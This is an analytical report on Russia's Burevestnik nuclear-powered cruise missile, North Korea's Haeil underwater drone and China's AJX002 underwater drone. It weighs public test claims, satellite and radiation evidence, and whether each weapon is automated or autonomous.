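Burevestnik is usually reported to have had at least 13 tests, two of them partly successful. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gave those figures in 2024 for tests since 2016. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its "flying Chornobyl" Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) gives the same figures but attributes them to American intelligence and Western analysts and dates them to 2019. If that date is right, the figures omit every later flight and are a poor guide to the missile's present reliability.

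The worst known accident occurred on 8 August 2019, when an explosion on a barge near Nyonoksa, a navy test range on the White Sea, killed five Rosatom employees. The Insider reports that two more people, reportedly military personnel, died later, probably of acute radiation sickness. The Barents Observer reports that the explosion happened shortly after a crew had raised a reactor unit from the seabed.

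Radiation levels rose briefly but sharply in the nearby city of Severodvinsk, showing that the accident was not an ordinary rocket explosion. Rosatom acknowledged a release and attributed it to an "isotope power source" for a liquid-fuelled rocket engine. Such a source produces heat from slow radioactive decay, without a chain reaction. Roshydromet, Russia's state weather service, then reported short-lived isotopes of strontium, barium and lanthanum in samples from the city. One of them, barium-139, has a half-life of about 83 minutes. An isotope power source would contain almost none of it, so its presence pointed to a reactor that had been running, or had briefly started up, around the time of the explosion.

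The isotopes were not enough to identify the weapon, because Poseidon also uses a small reactor. The Canadian news site Castanet reported in *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say* that Russian officials never named it. But in October 2019 Thomas DiNanno, an American diplomat, told a UN committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russians were recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile. He said the missile had been on the seabed since a failed test in early 2018.

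Burevestnik is the most likely explanation for the explosion, although the American intelligence behind DiNanno's claim remains secret. The claim fits the barge, the recovery work and the isotopes. A satellite image from May 2019 also supports it, showing a shelter on rails at Nyonoksa of a type that Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in satellite imagery at the Middlebury Institute in California, had already seen at Pankovo. Michael Kofman, an American specialist on the Russian military, thought the explosion probably involved a different weapon.

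### The flight claimed for October 2025

Putin had already claimed a successful test in October 2023. *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (Associated Press, 2023) noted that little was known about the missile and that many Western experts were sceptical.

On 26 October 2025 General Valery Gerasimov, chief of Russia's General Staff, told Putin that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres on nuclear power five days earlier. He said the flight lasted about 15 hours and the missile could fly farther. He also said earlier tests had not covered such a distance, which makes the 2023 success look more modest than it had sounded. *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (Liang and Karamitsu, 2025) confirms the distance and duration from the official transcript of the meeting.

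Dividing one by the other gives the average speed:

14,000 km ÷ 15 h ≈ 933 km/h

That is roughly three-quarters of the speed of sound. Gerasimov rounded the time, so even if his account is accurate, the true average could be from about 900 to 970 km/h.

The result is a sensible speed for a cruise missile, so the two figures are at least consistent with each other. It also helps settle a disagreement about the engine. The Russian military analyst Anton Lavrov has suggested a ramjet like Pluto's, but ramjets work poorly below the speed of sound. Gerasimov's figures match Hecla and Kemp's design much better, since they expected a high subsonic speed and a turbojet, which has a compressor.

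The calculation cannot show that the flight happened, because anyone who knew the missile's design speed could have multiplied it by 15. It also does not show how long the reactor ran or whether the missile was still working properly at the end. The defence ministry released no footage of the flight, according to The Insider.

The route is also unknown. Novaya Zemlya is about 850 kilometres long, so a missile that stayed beside it would have had to fly the archipelago's length more than 16 times. The Barents Observer suggests either a complicated course around the islands or a much longer one across northern Russia. Repeated laps over a closed range would test the engine as well as a long journey would, but would be a much easier test of navigation.

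Norway provided the best outside confirmation. Its military intelligence chief, Vice Admiral Nils Andreas Stensønes, confirmed a new test launch on Novaya Zemlya, according to Radio Canada International's *Norway says Russia launched Burevestnik missile from Novaya Zemlya in Arctic* (2025). Russia had not disclosed the location, so Norway was not simply repeating Moscow's announcement. Stensønes gave no further details, according to Vialko's *Norwegian intelligence reveals launch site of Russia's Burevestnik missile*, so his statement supports the launch and its location but not the flight's distance or duration, or the use of the reactor.

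### What satellites and radiation monitors can show

After Nyonoksa, Russia moved the tests from the White Sea to the more remote Novaya Zemlya, where they resumed in 2021, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. Outsiders have followed the programme there by looking for the same signs each year:

- Cargo ships bring supplies to Pankovo in early summer. The Barents Observer's *Supply season to Pankovo reactor-weapons test site has started* tracked three of them sailing north from Arkhangelsk in one such season.
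- Supplies and vehicles then appear at the site. In the summer of 2021, Arms Control Wonk (2021), a specialist blog, reported cargo ships at Pankovo and a growing stock of supplies in satellite images.
- Russia warns ships and aircraft to stay away from the area.
- Tracking aircraft land at Rogachevo, the archipelago's only airport, and observation ships take up positions on both sides of the islands.

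Ship movements and official warnings come from sources independent of the images, so together they are much stronger evidence than a photograph of a busy launch site. They are less useful for predicting when a test will happen. In August 2025, Lewis and Decker Eveleth, an analyst at CNA, both thought the activity at Pankovo resembled the run-up to earlier tests, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia poised to test 'flying Chernobyl' intercontinental missile ahead of Trump-Putin summit* (2025). Russia had closed the surrounding area for 9 to 12 August, and The Barents Observer later reported a closure until 25 August. The flight Gerasimov announced took place almost two months after that. Russia may have made shorter, unannounced flights in August, but the preparations alone could not show whether it had.

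An open-cycle nuclear engine should leave a radioactive trail, so radiation monitors could help confirm a flight. Thord Are Iversen, a Norwegian analyst of open-source evidence, told The Insider that he knew of no detection by Norwegian or international networks after the Novaya Zemlya flights. He cautioned that this does not prove the missile is clean, since the wind also affects what a station can detect.

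The physics supports his caution. Hecla and Kemp expect the engine to release radioactive argon, krypton and carbon. Argon-41, the main radioactive form of argon, has a half-life of about 110 minutes. Northern Norway is roughly 850 kilometres from Pankovo, so at a wind speed of 10 metres a second the air would take about a day to arrive, and more than 99.9 per cent of the argon-41 would have decayed by then. Many stations also sample the air through filters, which trap particles but let gases such as argon and krypton through, so a core that was shedding solid fuel should be easier to detect. The lack of readings is therefore weak evidence against a badly corroding reactor and almost no evidence against a working one.

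Aircraft can sample the air much closer to the source. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, citing flight-tracking data reported by *Newsweek*, wrote that an American WC-135R, which collects radioactive material from the air, spent about 14 hours over the Barents Sea in August 2025. The flight suggests that the US Air Force expected a test. There is no public information on what the aircraft collected, if anything.

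### Preparations in 2026 and a possible base

It is unclear whether Russia has finished testing Burevestnik. TASS reported that Gerasimov had announced the successful completion of testing in October 2025. But in May 2026 Putin said that work on the missile was "in the final stage", and by August Russia appeared to be preparing to fly it again.

By 23 August 2026, both of Russia's Il-976 aircraft, which record missile trajectories and test data, had reached Rogachevo, as had an A-50U radar aircraft. Iversen told The Insider that everything seemed to be in place for flight tests, following the same pattern as in previous years. He interpreted the ships' first move to their positions as a rehearsal. There appear to have been no subsequent public reports of a flight that season, though Russia could have kept a short or failed test secret.

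In September 2024, Eveleth identified a probable launch site under construction beside Vologda-20, a nuclear warhead store north of Moscow. The location would suit Burevestnik because crews could move warheads to the launchers quickly. But more than a year later, Putin told Gerasimov that Russia still had to "determine the possible uses" of the missile and begin preparing infrastructure for it. Either the Vologda site has another purpose, or construction was already further along than Putin implied. Neither Putin's statements nor the images show that a combat unit has the missile.

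Norway's confirmation and years of activity at Pankovo leave little doubt that Burevestnik exists and has flown. The case that it can reliably fly between continents rests on Gerasimov's account of a single flight.

The evidence for a nuclear role is stronger. Putin said in 2018 that the missile would carry a nuclear warhead, and its probable base is next to a warhead storage site. The warhead's yield is not public. A conventionally armed version would make little sense, because each launch would destroy a reactor to deliver an ordinary explosive.

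### What Burevestnik would decide for itself

Burevestnik could drift 15 to 30 kilometres off course during a 15-hour flight if it navigated only by measuring its own accelerations, as a ballistic missile does. A good aircraft system of this kind drifts by one or two kilometres an hour. The missile would therefore need to correct its course using satellite signals, the stars or the terrain below, but such corrections do not amount to autonomy.

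Gerasimov's account of the manoeuvres suggests that the missile followed a planned path. Liang and Karamitsu quote the transcript as saying that the missile "completed all prescribed vertical and horizontal maneuvers". TASS's English version has "all necessary" manoeuvres, so the word "prescribed" is not strong evidence by itself, but both versions describe a missile carrying out a test programme. Gerasimov concluded that it could evade air and missile defences, but he did not report that it had detected a radar or changed course in response to one.

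A missile can avoid many defences without making any decisions. Russia claims that Burevestnik can fly as low as 50 metres. At that height, the Earth's curvature would hide it from a radar on a 10-metre mast until it was about 40 kilometres away, leaving less than three minutes to react if it flew at 933 km/h. Planners could also route it around radars at known positions. But a radar aircraft at 9,000 metres could detect it from around 400 kilometres away, and could move after the missile was launched. To avoid the aircraft, the missile would have to detect it and choose another route, or receive new instructions.

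Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists argues that Burevestnik would be as vulnerable as any other cruise missile, and that a longer flight gives defenders more time to track it. If he is right, Russia has a reason to give the missile a way to respond to defences, but there is no public evidence that it has done so.

The idea that the missile could wait in flight has slightly more support. James Hockenhull, then Britain's chief of defence intelligence, said that it would have "a near indefinite loiter time". That describes how long the engine might keep it in the air, not whether it can receive an order to attack or what it would do if no order came. Peacetime patrols look unlikely because an open-cycle missile would release radioactivity throughout the patrol, and nothing public suggests that it can land. In the tests, ships wait to recover it from the sea.

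Retargeting Burevestnik in flight would not be a great technical leap. Newer versions of the Tomahawk, an American conventional cruise missile, can receive a new target by satellite link during flight, but a person chooses that target. A similar link would give Burevestnik's operators more control but would not by itself make the missile autonomous. No public source shows that Burevestnik has such a link.

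The argument for including Burevestnik in this report is its long flight time. An ordinary cruise missile with a range of 2,500 kilometres, flying at the same speed, would be in the air for less than three hours. Burevestnik might carry its warhead unattended for five times as long, which raises the same problem of recall as Poseidon's long voyage. The argument against is that Burevestnik has not been shown to do anything an ordinary cruise missile can't, except fly for longer. The public evidence supports calling it automated, but calling it autonomous in the strict sense would require evidence that it can choose its own route or respond to what it encounters.

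## Haeil, North Korea's underwater drone

Haeil ("tsunami") is an underwater drone that North Korea says it built to carry a nuclear warhead into enemy ports and naval formations. It almost certainly runs on batteries, and it would launch from the coast or while towed by a ship, not from a submarine. State media have used four names (Haeil, Haeil-1, Haeil-2 and Haeil-5-23), and outsiders do not know how many different designs these names refer to.

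### The tests North Korea has announced

The state news agency, KCNA, revealed the weapon on 24 March 2023, during large American and South Korean exercises. KCNA's *Important Weapon Test and Firing Drill Conducted in DPRK* (2023) says development began in 2012 and the weapon was named at the ruling party's January 2021 congress. It also says that engineers then ran more than 50 trials, that Kim Jong Un personally guided 29 weapon tests, and that a party meeting decided to deploy the drone.

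The same report described a test that had ended the day before. KCNA announced two more by 8 April, and the defence ministry announced a fourth in January 2024.

| Name | Dates | Time under way | Depth | Distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haeil | 21–23 March 2023 | 59 h 12 min | 80–150 m | not given | unknown |
| Haeil-1 | 25–27 March 2023 | 41 h 27 min | not given | 600 km | 7.8 knots |
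| Haeil-2 | 4–7 April 2023 | 71 h 6 min | not given | 1,000 km | 7.6 knots |
| Haeil-5-23 | announced 19 January 2024 | not given | not given | not given | unknown |

The Haeil-1 figures are in a North Korean statement reproduced in Seawaves' *DPRK underwater strategic weapon system test conducted*, and those for Haeil-2 are in KCNA's *Underwater Strategic Weapon System Tested in DPRK*. North Korea did not state the speeds, but they follow from the distances and times:

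600 km ÷ 41.45 h ≈ 14.5 km/h ≈ 7.8 knots

1,000 km ÷ 71.1 h ≈ 14.1 km/h ≈ 7.6 knots

In all three 2023 tests, the drone reportedly travelled in loops or zigzags off North Korea's east coast and then set off a test warhead underwater. The distances are therefore track lengths, and the drone may never have been far from shore.

Some sources, including H. I. Sutton's first article on Haeil-2, *North Korea's Mini-Poseidon*, give a much lower speed of 4.6 knots. At that speed, a 1,000-kilometre journey would take almost five days instead of three. The figure may come from mixing up the two tests, since dividing Haeil-1's distance by Haeil-2's time gives 4.6 knots.

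A battery-powered vehicle could sustain seven or eight knots for that long, though not easily. 38 North, an American publication on North Korea, found the claimed performance credible in *North Korea's New "Unmanned Underwater Nuclear Attack Craft"* (2023). It compared Haeil with the REMUS 620, an American battery-powered drone with a range of 500 kilometres.

That comparison favours Haeil, because the REMUS cruises at 2.5 knots and reaches eight only in short sprints. The energy needed to move a hull one kilometre through water rises roughly with the square of its speed, so travelling at 7.8 knots takes almost ten times as much energy as travelling at 2.5.

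Haeil's advantage over the REMUS is its size. Analysts estimate that the vehicle in the March photographs is 50 to 80 centimetres in diameter, compared with 32 for the REMUS. No photograph from that month shows its full length, but if it was 80 centimetres wide and 10 metres long, it would need very roughly 200 kilowatt-hours to cover 600 kilometres at 7.8 knots. Lithium-ion batteries holding that much energy would weigh about a tonne and a half, which is feasible in a vehicle displacing about five tonnes. Lead-acid batteries would weigh more than the whole vehicle. Haeil-2's 1,000 kilometres would take over 50% more energy, so the same hull would have little room to spare.

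The reported times of day are also consistent. Haeil-1, for example, left on the afternoon of 25 March and arrived on the morning of 27 March, which fits a journey of 41 hours. As with Burevestnik's claimed flight, this consistency does not prove that the tests took place, because these checks could have exposed only a careless fabrication.

The 2024 announcement is harder to check because the ministry did not give the date of the test, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea tests 'underwater nuclear system' to counter foes*. Daum's *N. Korea says it tested nuclear-capable underwater drones* reports that the ministry described Haeil-5-23 as "under development". This seems inconsistent with the earlier decision to deploy Haeil, unless Haeil-5-23 is a newer version.

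### The photographs

38 North worked from a few official pictures. Those from the first test show Kim sitting near the nose of a torpedo-like object, a cylinder moving through the water, and a plume rising from an underwater explosion. Two from the Haeil-1 test show part of a similar object at the surface and another plume.

The pictures do not show that the drone made a journey. An explosive charge lowered from a boat would produce the same kind of plume, and pictures of a vehicle moving near the surface are not evidence that it travelled at a depth of 80 metres. Sutton also noticed that North Korean video showed the drone running on the surface.

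38 North also found no support for the claimed development history. In his report to the 2021 congress, Kim mentioned an "underwater-launch nuclear strategic weapon" alongside long-range missiles and a nuclear-powered submarine, but he did not specifically mention a drone. KCNA said party leaders were informally told about the weapon at an arms exhibition in October 2021. None of the many pictures North Korea released of that exhibition shows such a vehicle, though this does not disprove the account, because North Korea could have kept a secret weapon out of the pictures.

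38 North concluded that the material could not confirm Haeil's existence, history, tests or performance. It still thought North Korea was able to build such a weapon, since the United States and the Soviet Union developed nuclear torpedoes in the 1950s.

The most informative photographs come from a different event, at which Kim inspected at least ten copies of a small warhead. State media published the photographs on 28 March 2023, and The Korea Times (2023) identifies the warhead as the Hwasan-31. A graphic on the wall behind showed cutaway drawings of the front sections of eight delivery systems, including Haeil, each apparently containing the same type of warhead. 38 North found that the warhead in the photographs was about the right size for the drone.

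The graphic is good evidence that North Korea wants others to see Haeil as a nuclear weapon, and fairly good evidence that its designers planned it as one. It does not show that anyone has fitted a warhead to the drone, and photographs of a casing cannot reveal its contents.

### A larger drone on parade

Trucks carried four much larger drones across Kim Il Sung Square on 27 July 2023, in a parade marking 70 years since the Korean War armistice. In a second article also titled *North Korea's Mini-Poseidon* (2023), Sutton compared the drones with the trucks' wheels and estimated that they were about 16 metres long and 1.5 to 1.6 metres across. State media did not give their designation.

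Sutton points out that a distance of 1,000 kilometres is much easier to believe for a vehicle of this size. It would have more than five times the volume of a hull 10 metres long and 80 centimetres wide, leaving far more room for batteries, but only about three times the drag. He suggests that the figures published for Haeil-2 in April may describe the larger vehicle. Three fittings near the stern look to him like air filters, which would allow a diesel engine to recharge the batteries near the surface. Running the engine would extend the drone's range but make it easier to detect.

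Haeil's stern closely resembles Poseidon's. The War Zone's *North Korea's New Nuclear Underwater Drone-Torpedo Follows Russia's Playbook* (2023) describes an apparent pump-jet, which is a propeller inside a duct, and folding fins arranged in a similar cross. It also notes that the smaller Haeil-2 had no obvious fins and that a third, similar vehicle appeared at an arms exhibition the same week. The three may be successive stages of one design. Vehicles shown on trucks could be mock-ups, so the parade is better evidence of what North Korea intends to build than of what it has working.

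Haeil resembles Poseidon mostly in appearance. Poseidon is supposed to use a nuclear reactor to travel 10,000 kilometres after launch from a submarine, about ten times the longest distance claimed for Haeil. According to The War Zone, North Korea had no submarine large enough to carry the paraded drone, so the drone would have to be launched from a pier, a floating platform or a modified ship. KCNA similarly said it could be launched from any coast or port, or while under tow. North Korea needs less range than Russia because 600 kilometres is enough to reach South Korea's coasts from many points along its own, and part of Japan from the southern end of its east coast.

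### South Korea's doubts

South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff responded on 27 March 2023 that the claim might be exaggerated or fabricated, citing a joint analysis with the United States. Sputnik's *South Korea Believes North's Underwater Nuclear Drone Report Exaggerated* (2023) also quotes them as saying that North Korea had been working on an uncrewed underwater vehicle, which was "still at an early (development) stage". They therefore accepted that a programme existed but doubted the announced performance.

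The presidential office was equally sceptical about Haeil-5-23. An official pointed out that North Korea had released no pictures of that test, according to Daum's *Seoul dismisses North Korea's claims of undersea nuclear weapons test*. The office said if a test had happened, it probably involved some kind of torpedo.

It also considered nuclear propulsion very unlikely, because nobody had developed a reactor that fits into a torpedo less than a metre wide, according to Yonhap's *S. Korea sees NK's claimed test of underwater nuclear attack drone* (2024). That reasoning applies to the smaller drones but not to the ones in the parade, which are about as wide as Poseidon is by some estimates. A stronger argument is that 38 North's *North Korea's Nuclear-Powered Missile Submarine* (2025) found no open-source report that North Korea had built or tested a reactor even for a submarine. The country's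 experimental light-water reactor, an industrial-sized plant on land, took almost 13 years to go from groundbreaking to first operation.

South Korea has not published the sonar recordings or other intelligence behind its assessments, so they too rest on official statements. The photographs and the South Korean statements make it likely that North Korea has built drones of this general type. No independent evidence shows that one has completed a long journey, and no public evidence shows that a military unit has them ready for use.

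### A port weapon, a hedge or propaganda

KCNA said Haeil was meant to attack naval groups and major ports. Naval groups are an implausible target because a drone travelling at eight knots cannot catch a carrier group under way, and like Poseidon it would first have to find one. Ships at anchor are a more plausible target, and The War Zone suggests that the drone could destroy parts of South Korea's fleet before they put to sea.

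Haeil's wave would be even less of a threat than Poseidon's. 38 North cites an estimate of about 10 kilotons for the small warhead, 1/200 of the two megatons that Hruby considers likely for Poseidon. By the square-root rule used for Poseidon, Haeil's wave would be about 1/14 as high at the same distance, all else being equal. The warhead could still throw up to a million tons of contaminated water into the air, which would fall over an area several miles across. That would be devastating in a harbour, although 38 North judges that the same warhead would destroy more if it were delivered by missile and exploded in the air.

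A surprise attack on a port would require the drone to leave long before the war began. At its claimed speed, it would take 41 hours to travel 600 kilometres, during which anti-submarine forces might find it or the political situation might change. 38 North therefore considers Haeil better suited to retaliation. North Korea could launch it together with its missiles, which might damage the anti-submarine forces that would otherwise hunt for it. But the missiles would do most of the damage long before the drone arrived.

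A stronger case for Haeil is that it avoids missile defences. Alex Neill of the Pacific Forum, a research institute, asked in The Washington Times (2023) whether such weapons were "a blind spot" for the United States and its allies, which had concentrated on stopping missiles. The drone could also be hard to destroy before launch if crews hid it in camouflaged shelters along the coast. According to The War Zone, it may offer an easier route to a second strike than submarine-launched missiles, which North Korea has struggled with. But Haeil is exposed to anti-submarine defences, and outsiders cannot judge how serious that exposure is without knowing how much noise the drone makes.

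It is less clear whether the hedge is worth a warhead. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more, according to Malay Mail's *Kim plans more powerful ICBMs, AI attack systems and drones* (2026). Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment argued that it would be unwise to spend scarce nuclear material on Haeil instead of on more mobile missiles, and he could not rule out a deception. The wall graphic strengthens his point, because a warhead that fits eight systems could go on a missile instead. Andrei Lankov, a Russian specialist on North Korea, replied that an underwater drone is easier to build than a ballistic missile because it does not have to survive re-entry into the atmosphere. Both may be right, since a drone that is easier to build would still use a scarce warhead.

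According to 38 North, Haeil's value is more political than military. By announcing the drone, North Korea signalled to South Korea and the United States that a first strike could not destroy all of its nuclear weapons. Panda said similarly in Reuters' *North Korea tests nuclear capable underwater drone* that the allies would have to worry about a vast number of possible delivery systems. Even a drone that barely works can have a political effect if it leads South Korea to spend money on defending its ports. Analysts quoted by Jung (2023), in *North Korea's underwater drones mean additional defense costs for Seoul*, urged the allies to take the weapon seriously even if North Korea had exaggerated the drone's abilities.

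In *North Korea's underwater threat demands vigilance*, the South Korean editorial writer Jeong recalls the torpedo attack that sank the corvette *Cheonan* in 2010. South Korea had detected a North Korean submarine leaving its base but had not expected it to enter South Korean waters. The attack is a good reason to watch North Korean harbours closely, but it provides little evidence about Haeil's performance because it involved a crewed submarine and an ordinary torpedo.

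### Steering and recall

KCNA's accounts of the 2023 tests describe a drone following a set pattern to a chosen point. They do not describe it detecting an obstacle, avoiding a pursuer or picking a target, and they do not mention artificial intelligence.

Even a preset course is hard to follow underwater, where satellite signals do not reach. The drone probably navigates by measuring its own accelerations. According to 38 North, naval systems of this kind typically have an error of up to 1.85 kilometres a day. If the error grew steadily, it would reach about 3 kilometres after Haeil-1's journey and 5.5 after Haeil-2's. A nuclear explosion 3 kilometres from a port could still contaminate the port, but a drone that had to enter the harbour would first need to raise an antenna to correct its position. As with Burevestnik, this correction would not make the drone autonomous.

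Even less is publicly known about how North Korea would control the warhead. The March 2023 report described crews of nuclear-capable cruise missiles practising how to authenticate an attack order and get launch approval, but it described no such procedure for Haeil. 38 North could not tell whether operators can contact the drone after launch, and expected an enemy to destroy the transmitters on land early in a war. A drone tethered to a ship could receive orders for longer if the ship survived.

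Neill worried that Haeil could loiter, and asked how a government could keep command of an automated nuclear weapon over a long period. An unnamed source familiar with naval operations told the same newspaper that, without a reactor, Haeil could wait near a target for only a limited time. North Korea has not claimed that Haeil can wait for an order to attack. On the public evidence, Haeil is an automated weapon that may be impossible to recall. Calling it autonomous goes further than North Korea's descriptions of the 2023 tests.

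### AI claims and new plans since 2024

North Korea does not appear to have announced another Haeil test since January 2024. Jeong's article, written in October 2026, lists tests only in 2023 and 2024. North Korea may also be developing other uncrewed vessels. Kiến Thức's *Bí ẩn tàu ngầm phóng lôi không người lái của Triều Tiên*, a Vietnamese article, describes a model of a small submersible torpedo boat at an arms exhibition in Pyongyang in October 2025. It suggests the boat may be uncrewed because no crew hatch is visible, but the only picture shows neither the bow nor the stern.

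The party congress of February 2026 set weapons goals for the next five years, including intercontinental missiles launched from underwater and what China Daily (2026) calls "AI unmanned attack" systems. That phrase could cover underwater drones as well as aircraft. The congress also committed the country to building more nuclear delivery systems of existing types, according to 38 North's *North Korea Tests New Theater Launch Platforms* (2026). State media published only a summary of Kim's report (38 North, *Expert Takes on North Korea's Ninth Party Congress*, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell what the full plan includes for Haeil.

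The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Korean Peninsula Update 2* describes a nuclear "trigger" structure designed to make responses automatic and prompt. As with Perimeter, the automation applies to the launch order rather than to the weapons.

On 15 October 2026 North Korea tested a torpedo called Zam-2.0 and said that AI helped it detect and steer towards targets. KCNA did not explain what it meant by AI, according to AP (2026), and some experts doubted that North Korean weapons could choose their own targets. The Maritime Executive's *North Korea Unveils "Nuclear-Capable" Drone Torpedo* (2023) had compared the paraded Haeil with Poseidon, but Zam-2.0 seems to be a different kind of weapon, a very fast anti-ship torpedo with a short running time. The Korea Times' *N. Korea tests new precision-guided torpedo using AI* (2026) reports that its rocket propulsion may let it travel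 inside a bubble of gas. Other countries have struggled to guide torpedoes at such speeds, so using AI to steer one would be difficult.

Two weeks later, Kim called for faster development of drones and military AI at another exhibition, as EconoTimes' *Kim Urges Drone Superiority and AI in North Korean Military Modernization* (2026) reports. These statements show that North Korea now advertises AI in its weapons, so its silence about AI in Haeil in 2023 is only weak evidence about what a later version might contain.

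Russian help could speed up such work, but the evidence for it is thin. *North Korea's new Congress to reset arms goals* (Shim, 2026) reports that Ukrainian officials have claimed Russia set up production of its drones in North Korea. South Korea's state-run Institute for National Security Strategy took the claim seriously without confirming it. For submarine reactors, 38 North found no open-source evidence of Russian assistance in 2025 beyond a few Ukrainian claims. Haeil's stern resembles Poseidon's, but North Korean designers could have copied the shape from video of Poseidon that Russia published in 2018.

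## China's large underwater drones and the claim that they are nuclear

AJX002 is a long, slender underwater drone that China displayed at a military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025. The official commentator called it a mine-laying system. Several news outlets had already called it nuclear-powered, nuclear-capable or both.

Russia and North Korea have themselves announced nuclear roles for Poseidon and Haeil, and the main doubt is how well those weapons work. China has made no such announcement about AJX002. The drone clearly exists, but the claim that it is nuclear came from outside observers.

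### The rehearsal photographs

Pictures from a parade rehearsal, posted on X on 16 August 2025, showed a torpedo-shaped vehicle 18 to 20 metres long with its designation painted on its side. Army Recognition's *China Prepares Debut of New Giant Unmanned Underwater Vehicle in Upcoming Parade* (2025) gave two reasons to suspect a nuclear connection. First, the drone resembled Poseidon in size and outline. Second, a reactor seemed more likely than other engines because pump-jets are inefficient at low speed and the drone had no mast to draw in air for a diesel.

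That argument leaves out batteries, which need no air. Batteries almost certainly power Haeil, which also appears to have a pump-jet. Army Recognition also reported that AJX002 might cruise at more than 30 knots for up to 200 hours on a disposable reactor. Those figures come from press coverage of a 2022 Chinese research proposal for a much smaller vehicle.

Unlike Army Recognition, some outlets did not hedge. An Indian news site, in *US, Japan Russia to be shaken; China to debut its powerful weapon*, called AJX002 "nuclear-powered and nuclear-capable". On the day of the parade, Wolf (2025), in the Fox News report *3 new Chinese weapons highlighted at military parade watched by Putin, Kim*, still called it nuclear-capable. She gave no evidence and listed only surveillance and reconnaissance as its uses.

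### Reading the hull

The most careful early analysis is in H. I. Sutton's *China Is About To Go Public On Its Massive XLUUV Programme* and Naval News' *What The World Is About To Learn About China's Extra-Large Underwater Drones*. The two are probably not independent, because Sutton writes for Naval News. Domino Theory's *Are China's New Underwater Drones the Future of Naval Warfare?* also credits Sutton with its argument against the Poseidon comparison.

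The vehicle towing the drone was a tank transporter of known size, which gave Sutton a scale. He estimated that the drone was only 1.1 to 1.2 metres across, about a sixteenth of its length. He then drew conclusions from what he could and could not see:

- **Lifting lugs.** Four lugs along the hull mean that a crane lowers the drone into the water. Two of them sit close together amidships, so the hull probably splits in half for transport, with the engine in the rear half and the payload in the front.
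- **Missing masts.** A surveillance drone would need masts for its sensors. AJX002 had none of any size, so Sutton thought it was almost certainly a weapon.
- **Number displayed.** Sutton counted five at the rehearsals, one of them possibly a spare, which suggested a type in operational use and not a lone prototype. He added that China has no record of faking equipment at parades.
- **Earlier trials.** Satellite images had already shown a similar drone, perhaps a couple of metres shorter, undergoing tests at Sanya on the island of Hainan.

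Sutton used the lugs and the Sanya trials to argue against a nuclear engine. The lugs are weak evidence, because a crane could lift a nuclear-powered vehicle too. The trials are stronger evidence. China had been testing at least five designs of extra-large drone since 2022, and Naval News considered it almost certain that none of those seen in testing was nuclear-powered. If AJX002 came out of that programme, there is less reason to think it is nuclear-powered.

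Neither article established the drone's purpose. Sutton suggested it could be a mine that moves itself into position and releases a torpedo when a ship passes, but he thought the front half might also hold a heavyweight torpedo or a cruise missile. Naval News called linking the drone to Poseidon "too much of a leap" at that stage. Both articles dealt mainly with propulsion. A compartment that can hold a heavyweight torpedo could also hold a nuclear warhead, so one cannot be ruled out from the hull alone.

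### What China said at the parade

Four AJX002s were at the back of the uncrewed maritime formation on 3 September, and two HSU100s led it. The HSU100 is another extra-large drone, about as long as the AJX002 but two to three metres thick, with raised masts and sonar along its sides.

Naval News' *China's New Giant Underwater Drone Increases Naval Mine Threat Around Taiwan* reports that the commentator described AJX002 as an uncrewed mine-laying system. The English text in China Daily's *March-past of China's V-Day parade begins with flag-guarding echelon* (2025) also lists a "mine-laying system", along with an underwater vehicle and a boat. In *China showcases Unmanned Combat Group in V-Day parade* (2025), state broadcaster CGTN gave the formation's tasks as hidden deployment, blockade, identifying targets independently and attacking in groups.

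The hull fits that description. Naval News estimated that if lithium batteries fill half the hull, the drone has a range of about 1,000 nautical miles (1,850 kilometres), and possibly much more. It compared the drone with the Norwegian HUGIN Endurance, which is about as wide and half as long and has a range of 1,200 nautical miles.

By the same arithmetic used for Haeil, AJX002 doesn't need a reactor to be a useful weapon around Taiwan. A hull of its size displaces about 20 tonnes and would need very roughly 700 kilowatt-hours, or about five tonnes of lithium-ion batteries, to cover 1,000 nautical miles at 5 knots. On those batteries it would travel less than a fifth of the 10,000 kilometres that Russia claims for Poseidon.

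Naval News also judged AJX002 not manoeuvrable enough to attack inside an enemy port. It has no fins or thrusters at the front, cannot hover, and probably needs hundreds of metres to turn. This is a good argument that it lays mines in open water, but a weaker one against a nuclear role, since a large nuclear warhead could destroy a port from outside.

A government can of course mislabel a weapon. But China was not shy about nuclear weapons that day. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons At China's 2025 Victory Day Parade*, the announcer clearly separated the nuclear systems from the conventional ones, and the nuclear formation contained five:

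- the DF-61, a new intercontinental missile on a mobile launcher
- the DF-31BJ, probably the version of an existing intercontinental missile that China is loading into its new silos
- the DF-5C, a liquid-fuelled intercontinental missile that, according to the Pentagon, is meant to carry a multi-megaton warhead
- the JL-3, a submarine-launched missile
- the JL-1, a ballistic missile launched from the H-6N bomber

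The parade that included AJX002 was the first in which China showed land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear weapons together. This was a good opportunity to present a nuclear underwater drone alongside them, but China placed AJX002 with the uncrewed boats.

This evidence has limits, because China did not display its whole nuclear arsenal. Rodgers and Williams (2025), in *Parading China's Nuclear Arsenal Out of the Shadows*, point out that it showed only nuclear systems they believe can reach the continental United States. It left out the nuclear version of the shorter-range DF-26 missile, while a conventional version, the DF-26D, appeared elsewhere in the parade. A weapon that China shows as conventional can therefore also have a nuclear version. A drone with a range of 1,000 nautical miles would also be a shorter-range system. The parade is strong evidence that China presents AJX002 as conventional,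 but it does not rule out an unseen nuclear version.

Army Recognition, which had helped to spread the claim, then withdrew it. Its article *China to reinforce naval pressure over Taiwan Strait* found "no evidence to support nuclear propulsion or nuclear warhead carriage". Janes' *Chinese military parade highlights rapid progress towards modernisation* (2025) noted that the drone resembled Poseidon but reported no confirmed sign of a similar engine. Janes expected the drone to lay mines, gather intelligence, hunt submarines and perhaps carry out strikes.

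Later assessments treat China's underwater drones as a serious conventional threat. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, his testimony to a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) called China's undersea build-up arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. Lo and Chen (2026) judge in *Assessing the Progress of China's Underwater Warfare*, published in Taiwan's naval journal, that China is moving from technical trials to operational deployment. The uses that concern them are intelligence-gathering and blockade.

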